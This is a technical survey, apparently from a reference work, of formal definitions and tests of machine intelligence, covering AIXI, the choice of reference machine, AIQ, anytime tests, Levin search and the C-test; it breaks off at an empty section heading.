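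In 2007 Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the theorem behind this claim doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never try an action that looks unpromising, and so never find out that it misjudged that action. The size of this problem depends on the reference machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce it.

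### Why computation costs nothing

The formula depends only on which actions an agent takes after each history, not on how it chooses them, so an agent could do any amount of computation between observations without lowering its score. AIXI, the most intelligent agent by this measure, could not be built, because no program can carry out its calculation. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) acknowledges that the theory behind such agents assumes infinite computational resources.

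Legg and Hutter left resources out deliberately. They called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention the limits. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent just because they exceeded the old limits. For the same reason, they criticized a definition by W. D. Smith that uses only problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Legg and Hutter thought that if a breakthrough allowed machines to solve harder problems, those machines would surely be more intelligent.

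Legg and Hutter also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't normally call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller, but if we divided by resources, it would score far higher. We might say that the rat's brain was a better design. Legg and Hutter accepted that kind of judgement, and described finding the algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI, but they thought efficiency was a separate quantity from intelligence.

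The argument that limits are superfluous works only if a machine's limits affect its score. Here the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent computes. In chess without a clock, for example, a machine that takes a century over each move can score as well as one that takes a second. Slowness could lower the score if a round passed every second and a machine that hadn't finished calculating did nothing in that round. The score would then describe a program together with its hardware. The LessWrong defender of plain bits reached the same conclusion about optimization power.

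The measure accounts for how quickly an agent learns from experience. If the rewards halve every round, an agent that takes three rounds to find the right action has already missed seven eighths of the total. Legg and Hutter said that a fast learner could be thought of as "data efficient". However, the measure does not penalize an agent for thinking longer about each observation.

Block's lookup table doesn't trouble them either. If a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Leike and Hutter later proved that such a table could come arbitrarily close to the maximum score on a version of the measure with discounting. Rewards far in the future barely count in that version, so an agent can store AIXI's first moves and act arbitrarily afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 90 moves are enough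 to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even if the agent received only two possible signals in each round, the table would need about 10²⁷ entries.

### A definition that nobody can compute

Every finite table of AIXI's moves is computable, since some program contains the table and prints it. But no single program can produce the tables for every length, because AIXI itself is not computable. Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that a program can find nearly optimal actions in a weaker sense. It keeps revising a guess and settles on a good action after finitely many revisions, but an observer can't be sure when it has settled.

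The score is also uncomputable, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter called this the formula's main drawback, but argued that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compared their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run many tests and accept that they might miss a pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter thought it better to keep the ideal definition and improve the tests, perhaps by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute.

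This answers the complaint that the measure is impractical, but AIXI's uncomputability causes another problem. Every environment in the sum is computable and AIXI isn't, so no environment can contain AIXI. The best agent in the theory therefore can't model itself as part of the world it acts in, or model other agents like itself. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings, and add that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that can reason about others of their own kind.

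Genewein and colleagues also report that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. In the brute-force versions, each equal step in intelligence takes much more computation than the last. The formula includes no penalty for computation, but the amount available may largely determine the score of any agent that someone could actually run.

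## How the choice of environments and goals decides the score

Universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, which depends on a reference machine that Legg and Hutter didn't specify. They reasoned that switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but warned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Later work showed that the choice of machine can reverse almost any ranking of agents.

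### A machine built for chess

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed how to build a reference machine that favours any chosen environment. Suppose you choose chess, which added almost nothing to Deep Blue's score in the earlier example. On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program "1" runs chess, which gives chess a weight of 1/2. Every other program starts with a long row of zeros, followed by the program an ordinary machine would run. The machine is still universal, because it can run any program placed after the zeros. But with 20 zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than one millionth. An agent's score is then half its success at chess plus a negligible amount for everything else, so Deep Blue outranks every agent that plays worse chess.

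### Traps and dogmas

Leike and Hutter proved more general results in 2015. They let the weights be almost any positive numbers that sum to at most 1, and scaled success so that receiving full reward forever scores 1.

The first kind of rigged measure gives a good agent a low score. Once we know the first action of an AIXI built on one machine, we can describe a heaven-or-hell environment, like Hutter's, in which that action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. If the measure uses a second machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most about 0.001. An agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

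Making a poor policy look good takes a subtler trap. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. As long as the agent follows this policy, the trap behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. Once the agent deviates, it never receives another reward. Leike and Hutter call weights that favour such a trap a *dogmatic prior*. (A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with.)

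Suppose the trap has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. An AIXI built on these weights initially assigns a probability of about 99% to being in the trap. While it does nothing, the trap and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so that probability never changes. Any other action has about a 1% chance of being harmless, so its expected reward is at most about 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as the expected reward from doing so is above 0.01.

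On a machine with a strong enough dogma, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter proved that for every policy a program can carry out, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. A dogma can also ruin AIXI's score on an ordinary machine, because AIXI will copy a terrible policy if its dogma favours that policy. For example, in a game that awards points for predicting bits, a dogma in favour of getting only every third bit right would leave AIXI with a third of the points, while guessing at random would get half.

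If agents act for a fixed number of rounds, some machine gives them all the same score. This machine treats the start of every program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions. All the keys have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its average score.

Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective, and that AIXI is the best agent only relative to the choice of machine. Dropping the weights doesn't make the measure objective. Without them, one agent is better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No agent meets that standard against any other, because wherever two policies first differ, whichever choice you pick, some environment gives it full reward and the other nothing.

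### Why the invariance argument doesn't help

Switching machines can change program lengths only by a limited amount, but that can still change an environment's weight enormously. The weight halves with every extra bit, so a 1,000-bit translator between machines can change it by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, adds that the limit matters most for long programs, whereas short ones carry most of the weight. The formula is what Hernández-Orallo calls a "metadefinition", because a suitable choice of machine can turn it into virtually any measure of performance.

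The invariance argument does work for prediction. A predictor that starts with strange weights makes extra mistakes, but only a limited number, because each mistake is evidence against those weights. The dogmatic AIXI gets no evidence against its weights, because it always does nothing and so never tests them.

One response is to allow only machines that can imitate each other with short translators. Leike and Hutter considered this and found that someone would still have to choose the machine that the others must resemble. The limit on translator length would also have to be extremely tight, because in the example above ordinary programs need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine and the favoured policy, and a policy of "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. Leike and Hutter also report that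 Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily other machines simulate them, but found that the calculation has no stable answer.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy says the measure has no invariance property except as scores approach zero, where it means very little.

### Too much bias or no measure at all

Even if nobody chooses the reference machine to favor a particular agent, a small minority of environments decides the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. At most about 10³⁰ environments have programs that short, while infinitely many need longer ones.

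The figure of 100 bits depends on how programs are written. Hernández-Orallo considers codes made of equal-length characters, with one character reserved to mark the end of a program. If every program describes a different environment, those of up to 100 bits carry about 80% of the weight when characters are 4 bits long, but only 0.2% when they are 12 bits long. Alexander's point still holds with a different cutoff because, as Hibbard had noted, a finite number of environments always determines all but a tiny part of the score.

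Hibbard also questioned whether Occam's razor supports giving shorter programs more weight. A short program deserves extra weight when it is an answer, such as an explanation of what an agent has seen. But the programs in the formula are environments that test the agent, and longer ones tend to be harder, so there is a case for giving them more weight. An infinite list of environments makes that impossible, along with equal weights.

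A finite list of environments allows equal weights, but Hibbard proved a version of the No Free Lunch theorem showing that equal weights can make the measure useless. He considered environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment, there is another that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent can't tell which of the two it is in until it takes that action, and then it can't return to that state to use what it learned.

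Hibbard argued that the physical universe meets this condition too, since thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state exactly. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments where the past helps predict the future, and someone has to decide which those are.

### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, concludes more broadly from Leike and Hutter's results that any claim about the intelligence of a program alone is subjective. A program does nothing until a machine runs it, and the same code could behave differently on another machine. Bennett writes the program as f₁, the machine that interprets it as f₂, and the world in which it pursues goals as f₃, so success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)). He calls the mistake of treating intelligence as a property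 of f₁ alone *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who thought that a non-physical mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) repeats the criticism and says that AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

Bennett's objection applies to AIXI, whose behaviour changes with the machine it uses to weigh explanations. It applies less well to universal intelligence, because that measure scores a policy. A policy specifies what the agent does after every history, so the score already includes the effect of the agent's hardware. Legg and Hutter's reference machine runs only the environments' programs. Scoring a program together with its hardware would therefore answer Bennett's objection but not Leike and Hutter's.

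Bennett's alternative treats mind, body and environment as one system. A task is a set of situations with a set of correct responses, and the best policy is the least specific one that still gives only correct responses. Bennett counts all tasks equally, because Bennett thinks any other weighting would imply that the environment prefers some goals. But the list of tasks depends on the vocabulary used to describe them, so the measure still depends on a choice of vocabulary. Allowing every possible description removes that choice and gives an upper limit on intelligence, though Bennett accepts that no finite system can reach it.

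### Balancing reward and punishment

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose restricting reference machines so that an environment keeps the same complexity when its rewards and punishments are swapped. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and every program begins with a keyword that specifies whether it encodes the original environment or the swapped version. Given a suitable encoding of environments, any reference machine can be modified this way.

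An agent that always presses the same button might earn 0.3 by luck in one environment, but it would lose 0.3 in the twin. Its total score is zero, as is the score of every agent that ignores its rewards. An agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the negative of the other's score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that if a measure of this kind gives zero to every agent indifferent to the sign of its rewards, it must also have this symmetry for all other agents.

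This repair stops idle agents from earning a high score. It also gives Deep Blue a score of zero, even on a symmetric version of Hibbard's chess machine, because Deep Blue plays to win whether winning brings reward or punishment. But a chess program that could work out from its rewards whether to win or lose would still get the highest score on that machine, even if it could do nothing else. Symmetry therefore removes the credit for blind luck but not the bias towards chosen environments. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* even uses the cancelling to create bias, with a machine on which all environments but one cancel out for certain agents, so that the remaining environment decides their scores.

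The symmetric score also assumes that every agent wants reward, which makes it less universal in one respect. Alexander and Hutter compare an agent that reliably earns punishments to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. Ignoring the minus sign would credit such an agent for pursuing a different goal. They regard both versions as valid, the signed score as a measure of performance and the unsigned score as a measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

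### Weights from our own world

Researchers could also fit the weights to the world we live in. Legg suggested in 2007 that complexity might be measured relative to a body of knowledge such as Wikipedia. An environment's weight would then depend on the length of the shortest program that can run it when given that knowledge. A street full of cats takes a very long program to describe from scratch, but a far shorter one if descriptions of streets and cats are already available. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a LessWrong post, similarly proposes updating the weights using data from our universe.

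Hibbard's version uses an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and sets a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. Physical quantities are largely numerical, so short programs that do arithmetic tend to produce worlds somewhat like ours, in which similar actions have similar results.

Real data would weaken many dogmatic priors. The historical record shows people doing all sorts of things and still receiving rewards, which is evidence against an environment that punishes everything except idleness. It can't rule out an environment that punishes only something nobody has tried. This approach also deliberately gives up universality, since an agent suited to very different worlds would get little credit. Legg acknowledged that people who want such a measure may not want a truly universal one. Genewein and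 colleagues objected in 2026 that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours, which suggests that giving up universality could be worthwhile.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the weights an explicit part of the definition. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, introduced *pragmatic general intelligence*, which separates goals from environments and lets the person doing the measuring weight both. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates it as an agent's expected performance on goals and environments drawn according to those weights, over the time each goal naturally takes. (An "efficient" version also accounts for computation.)

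Suppose a household robot succeeds at 80% of chores and can't play chess, while Deep Blue plays perfect chess and can't do chores. If chores have 90% of the weight and chess has 10%, the robot scores 0.72 and Deep Blue scores 0.10. Reversing the weights gives the robot 0.08 and Deep Blue 0.90. Each ranking is correct for its weights, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing them. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel suggests weighting environments by an "embodied communication prior", based on the social interactions of agents with bodies.

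Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the reference machine may be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, using a machine with short programs for chess environments would give a measure of chess intelligence. Goertzel's weights also determine which kind of intelligence is measured, and they are much easier for other people to inspect and dispute.

### Letting environments vote

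Alexander avoids numerical weights by treating environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and the size of the margin doesn't matter. The hard part is getting a result from infinitely many votes. Alexander wanted a rule that respects unanimous votes, and under which the result between two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow's theorem, a famous result about elections, says that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, every such rule makes one voter a dictator. (The third candidate here is "the agents are equally intelligent".)

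With infinitely many voters, other rules exist. Each corresponds to an *ultrafilter*, which is a list of the groups of voters that can win an election. For any group, the list includes either that group or the group of all other voters, but not both. The voters shared by two winning groups also form a winning group.

If no environment is a dictator, no finite group of environments can decide a comparison. The environments below 100 bits, which determine nearly all of the score in Legg and Hutter's formula, therefore have no effect on the ranking. If agent A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A also ranks above C. However, the method doesn't measure how much more intelligent one agent is than another. Different ultrafilters can also produce different rankings, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can give a specific example of the kind of ultrafilter required.

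The method can also give strange results. If an agent acts like a genius when its first observation is an even number and like a fool when it is odd, any given ultrafilter will rank it as exactly equal either to an agent that always acts like a genius or to one that always acts like a fool.

### How complex a rival has to be

Kosoy wanted a measure that could recognize agents, including people, without first assuming what their goals are. We might call a policy intelligent if it is the best possible policy for some goal, but every policy passes that test, because the goal could be to do exactly what the policy does. Kosoy's measure subtracts the complexity of the goal:

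*g = K(simplest policy that does at least as well) − K(goal) − cost of the prior*

K is Kolmogorov complexity. The prior describes what the agent is assumed to believe about its environment at the start. The penalty on a prior is how far it departs, in bits, from the standard weighting by program length. A policy's score is its highest g across all combinations of goal and prior.

Suppose that, for some goal and prior, every policy that does as well needs a program of at least 500 bits. If the goal takes 40 bits to describe and the prior takes 60, subtracting both gives the policy a score of at least 400. If the goal is to copy the policy, the goal's description has to contain a description of the policy, so subtracting it leaves a score of roughly zero. A dogmatic prior doesn't raise the score either, because its description also has to contain the policy's.

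With the goal and prior fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, but applied to policies instead of outcomes, with simpler policies treated as more likely by default.

The formula adds and subtracts complexities without turning them into weights, so switching reference machines changes g by at most a constant. The order of two policies is therefore more reliable when their scores are far apart. If the constant is 1,000 bits, switching could reverse the order of two policies that score 400 and 600. A policy can also get a high score by achieving just one goal, if that goal is hard for simpler policies to achieve.

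In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader objected that a later version of the measure might give low scores to some very capable agents, because optimization algorithms can be short. An exhaustive planner, for example, needs little more than a search routine and descriptions of its goal and environment. Kosoy has also defined a version that adds computing time and memory to the complexity of a policy, so exhaustive search no longer counts as simple. Its scores depend on how heavily each resource is weighted.

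## Turning the universal measure into a test

Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's success over infinitely many environments, lets each one run forever, and weights them by a quantity that nobody can compute. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced all three with versions a computer can handle and called the resulting test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

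### How the AIQ test works

The test creates environments by writing programs at random, one coin flip per bit, so shorter programs turn up more often, in line with the formula's weights. The agent's score is a plain average of its results, and nobody has to compute any environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The formula counts only the shortest program for each environment, whereas in the test every program that produces an environment adds to its chance of coming up, with the shortest adding the most.

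In most programming languages, nearly all random strings are invalid programs, so Legg and Veness chose BF, a language with eight symbols in which any string of symbols is a valid program. Its instructions move a pointer along a tape of numbers, add or subtract one from the current number, read, write and loop. They added an instruction that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance. In each round, the program can read the agent's past actions and writes two numbers. The first becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second is the observation.

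Some random programs never finish a round, so Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, which left about 90% of them. They also discarded programs that lacked either an instruction to read the agent's actions or one to write a result.

The test gives every environment the same fixed number of rounds and counts each round equally. It drops the formula's cap on total reward because there is no way to know whether a random program will stay within it. Discounting would have kept the total finite, but it would have given the least weight to late rounds, when the agent has learned the most.

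A random sample can raise an agent's score by including easy environments, so Legg and Veness compared agents on the same programs. They also ran each program twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. Alexander and Hutter later studied the same symmetry. Finally, Legg and Veness sorted programs into groups by length and by the patterns of symbols in them, ran more programs from the groups where an agent's results varied most, and corrected for the uneven sampling. Sorting made the test roughly four times as efficient.

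### The agents and their scores

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random ignores both observations and rewards. Freq tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations. The next three are versions of *Q-learning*, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action after each observation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also uses each reward to update its estimates for earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) sets its own learning rate. The last agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and simulating possible futures before it acts.

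With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents finished in exactly that order, as Legg and Veness had expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. With fewer rounds, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost first place because its complex model takes a long time to learn. As with the hasty agent and the explorer, which agent scores highest depends on how long the test runs.

MC-AIXI scored higher the more futures it simulated before each action. Letting its model use more of the recent past stopped helping at a depth of about eight, though the error margins were too wide to be sure. Like the original definition, the test does not lower the score for using more computation.

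Legg and Veness acknowledged that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. The believable ranking of six agents is modest support for their test, especially since five of the agents are simple and three of those are variations on one method. The ranking also came from a single reference machine, though they were somewhat reassured that it was the first one they had tried and that small changes to it made little difference.

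### Repeating the experiment

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the test and found similar scores for Freq and the three Q-learning agents, but not for MC-AIXI. In preliminary figures from the slides for an earlier talk, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský 2016), the four simpler agents came within 1.4 points of their original scores. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than it originally had with 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower with 100,000. Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI, so the difference may come from the settings rather than the test.

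The replication also corrected Legg and Veness's finding that changing the number of available actions made no qualitative difference. In Vadinský's early results, every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew, and the ranking changed. This may be because the agents' settings were too specific to the standard five actions.

MC-AIXI's scores depended heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 combinations with 100,000 rounds. Versions that planned only one round ahead averaged about 40 points, while those that planned further averaged about 49. The worst group of settings averaged 27 and the best 52, a wider gap than the one between different agents' best scores. Legg and Veness had wondered whether a deeper memory would help in episodes longer than 50,000 rounds. It didn't help here, since in the best-performing branch, versions with a memory depth of eight averaged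 52 and those with a depth of 16 or 32 averaged 50.

When someone tries 840 versions of an agent and reports the best AIQ score, it is harder to tell how much of that score is due to the agent and how much to the search for the best version. The score doesn't include the work done in that search.

Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning, which dates from 1989, with two newer methods that train neural networks, including Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), from 2017. Given enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores. Q-learning did better at the start, and PPO learned faster than the other new method. Vadinský and Zeman took these differences in learning speed as a sign that the test is useful. But the similar maximum scores suggest that the environments may be too simple to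 separate strong agents, a concern Vadinský had already raised in 2018.

### A test that adapts to its subject

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already argued that drawing environments according to the formula's weights would make a poor test. They estimated that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, so the test would draw the same trivial environments repeatedly. Banning repeats would turn the sample into little more than a list of environments from simplest to most complex.

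Choosing longer programs doesn't guarantee harder environments. Suppose an environment becomes complicated only after the agent makes one particular sequence of 20 choices, each between two actions. An agent choosing at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the complicated part.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore restricted the environments. The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards within a set number of actions, which excludes environments that give the same rewards whatever the agent does, as well as Hutter's heavens and hells. Ordinary draughts fails this requirement because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Giving more points for a later loss would fix this. Rewards must also range from −1 to 1 and average zero for an agent that acts at random.

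The test was also meant to take speed into account, but adding up the rewards earned in a fixed time favours agents that act very fast and are only slightly better than random. Averaging the rewards instead lets an agent score well by acting at random until it is ahead and then stopping. The test therefore counts only a fraction of the agent's rewards, starting with the earliest. The fraction is the share of the available time that had passed when the agent last acted. If an agent takes ten actions in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops, only its first reward counts.

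The full test starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit grows by half, and the complexity changes by half the agent's average reward, so an average of 0.4 raises the complexity by 20% and −0.4 lowers it by 20%. An agent could fail on purpose to get back to easier environments, but the negative rewards would lower its score. No environment appears twice, so memorizing answers doesn't help. The score is the average over all environments so far, so an examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call this an *anytime* test.

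Starting with a microsecond time limit greatly lowers the scores of slow subjects. The first 35 environments take about three seconds altogether, and someone who needs a full second to act scores zero in all of them. If they then average 0.5 over the next ten, their overall score is only 0.11, while a machine that averaged 0.5 throughout would score 0.5. To reach 0.25, the person would have to keep up that average for 35 environments after the first 35, and the last would run for 16 days. An examiner can avoid this by starting with a longer limit, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow, but that requires knowing something about the subject beforehand.

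Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed testing agents under a fixed time budget in environments drawn from a large space of games. The agent decides when to stop practising, and only the episodes after that count towards its score. An agent that reasons without learning can skip the practice, while one that evolves its strategy by trial and error can spend most of the budget on it.

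### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave 20 people and a Q-learning program a simplified version of the anytime test, which did not adapt to the subject or take speed into account. The people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Each exercise used a board of three to nine cells with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the board by repeating the same sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The player saw only neutral symbols and had to work out which character was which, and where Good would go next. The test used seven boards and 350 moves in all, or about 23 minutes at four seconds a move.

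On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.51). Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, so the exercises did track difficulty to some extent. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that a test on which it scored about the same as university staff was probably not general enough.

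The set-up favoured the program in several ways. The researchers had tuned it by trying 400 combinations of settings, each for 1,000 sessions, on random environments of various sizes, while the people had one sitting. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, add that the boards were simple enough for Q-learning to store much of what it needed in its table, and that people couldn't use what they had learned on one board to do better on the next. Good and Evil also never reacted to the player, so social skills didn't help.

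Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the underlying problem was the preference for simple environments, which leaves little room for rich interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness blamed these particular environments, suspecting that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also pointed out that the boards didn't come from a universal programming language, although the definition requires one.

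Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If they were right, a faithful test should produce similar scores, and rejecting the test for that reason means trusting our ordinary judgement of who is intelligent over the definition. An experiment with 20 people and seven small boards can't settle this, but it does show that a test can measure difficulty sensibly for people and for programs and still fail to put them on a believable common scale.

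### What the tests keep from the definition

*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) applies the theory's idea of program length to language models, which have to compress data by writing code that generates it. An examiner can run the code and measure its length without knowing the true Kolmogorov complexity of the data. But the model's answer doesn't affect what data it receives, so the test leaves out the interaction between agent and environment and never requires exploration. Legg and Veness had made a similar complaint about the C-test, an older test in which people continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j.

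The AIQ test keeps the interaction and the preference for short programs. Sampling loses little. An environment with a single 30-bit program has only about one chance in 100,000 of appearing among 10,000 random programs, but the formula also gives it almost no weight. The time limit loses more, because it removes every environment that needs more than 1,000 steps to compute its response, including any with an opponent that needs a lot of computation.

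The anytime test can include harder environments, but it doesn't use fixed weights, and two agents may be scored on quite different problems. It also excludes heavens and hells, so an agent earns no credit for avoiding a mistake that would rule out any further reward.

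## Measuring how hard a task is

A long program can describe an easy environment. Legg and Hutter imagine one with so many relationships between actions and observations that an agent could rarely predict what it will see next. This environment is highly complex, but it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is as good as any other policy. The rules of chess, by contrast, fit into a fairly short program, but playing well is still hard.

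Legg and Hutter distinguish a problem's difficulty from its complexity, and call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight each environment by its complexity, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the world rather than to solutions.

The length of the simplest good solution doesn't account for its running time. A short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, so perfect chess would be easy if we measured only length. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so the program could not finish in any practical amount of time. A measure of *task difficulty* has to count all the search and computation needed to find an acceptable solution.

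### Levin search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check. His method, *Levin search*, tries every program. Some programs never stop, so it works in phases with time limits and gives shorter programs more time. In phase 12, for example, each 10-bit program gets 4 steps, each 11-bit program gets 2 and each 12-bit program gets 1. The next phase doubles these allowances and adds the 13-bit programs.

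The phase in which a program succeeds depends on its length and its running time. Levin's measure, *Kt*, adds the two together:

*Kt = program length in bits + log₂(running time in steps), for whichever program makes the sum smallest*

Suppose a 10-bit program solves one problem in 2²⁰ steps and a 25-bit program solves another in 2⁵, or 32, steps. If no other program does better, both problems have a Kt of 30. There are at most 1,024 programs of 10 bits, so running each for 2²⁰ steps takes at most about 1.07 billion steps. There are at most 33.6 million programs of 25 bits, and running each for 32 steps has the same limit. Judged by program length alone, the first problem would look far easier. Each extra bit of Kt doubles the work, so a problem with a Kt of 40 takes about a thousand times as much searching as either of these.

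A computer can calculate Kt, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because it never has to wait for a program that might run forever. In practice this works only for easy problems. A search of a billion steps takes a computer seconds, but finding a Kt of 100 would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Kt also depends on the reference machine, since someone could modify Hibbard's so that a one-bit program plays chess well.

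### Conceptual jumps

Ray Solomonoff, who pioneered the use of program lengths as probabilities, proposed a closely related measure in the 1980s:

*conceptual jump size = running time ÷ prior probability of the program*

If the prior probability comes from flipping a coin for each bit, the 10-bit program has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰. Its jump size is 2²⁰ × 2¹⁰, or 2³⁰. The 25-bit program also has a jump size of 2³⁰, so with this prior the logarithm of the jump size is Kt.

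The two measures differ once the solver has learned something. Suppose it has learned a routine from earlier problems that makes up 15 bits of the 25-bit program, and it can call that routine with a 5-bit name. The program shrinks to 15 bits, its probability rises to 1 in 2¹⁵, and the jump size falls from 2³⁰ to 2²⁰. The problem is about a thousand times easier for this solver, although the problem hasn't changed. Solomonoff wanted to use jump sizes to plan a machine's education, ordering the problems so that each jump was small enough to be feasible. Two jumps of 2²⁰ take about two million steps in total, while a single jump of 2⁴⁰ takes about a trillion.

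Prior learning also matters because Levin search assumes that a candidate's failure doesn't help in choosing the next one. Yudkowsky's critics questioned this assumption in the case of the uniform string and the song. A method that learns from graded feedback is itself a program, so Levin search would eventually run it, but each extra bit of the method's code doubles the wait. For a method that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the search would need about 10³⁰¹ times as many steps as the method does. Someone who already has the method can use it at once, so a huge Kt doesn't mean that a task is hard for a trained person or an existing AI system.

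### The C-test

Designers of IQ tests usually measure a question's difficulty by counting how many people get it wrong. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo introduced the *C-test* (C for comprehension), in which a computer calculates each question's difficulty before anyone takes the test. Each question is a series of letters, and the test-taker has to give the next letter.

The letter series came from a small imaginary computer with a few instructions for moving through the alphabet. Hernández-Orallo measured the difficulty of each series by the complexity of its simplest explanation, using a variant of Kt. The explanation had to capture a pattern, so a program that just listed the letters didn't count. He also rejected any series with a rival explanation that was about as simple but gave a different continuation, since a test-taker could reasonably have chosen that answer.

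The series *a, d, g, j* has a difficulty of 9, and the next letter is *m*. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a difficulty of 12. It interleaves one series that runs backwards (*a, z, y, x*) with another that skips every second letter (*a, c, e*), so the next letter is *g*.

When people took the test, they got fewer answers right as the computed difficulty rose, and their scores correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test. This is good evidence for the measure, because the calculation used no data about people. It is weaker evidence that the test would work for machines. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about a thousand lines that couldn't do much besides take IQ tests, but it got roughly average human scores on several of them, and IQ tests include letter series like these.

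### One scale for animals, people and machines

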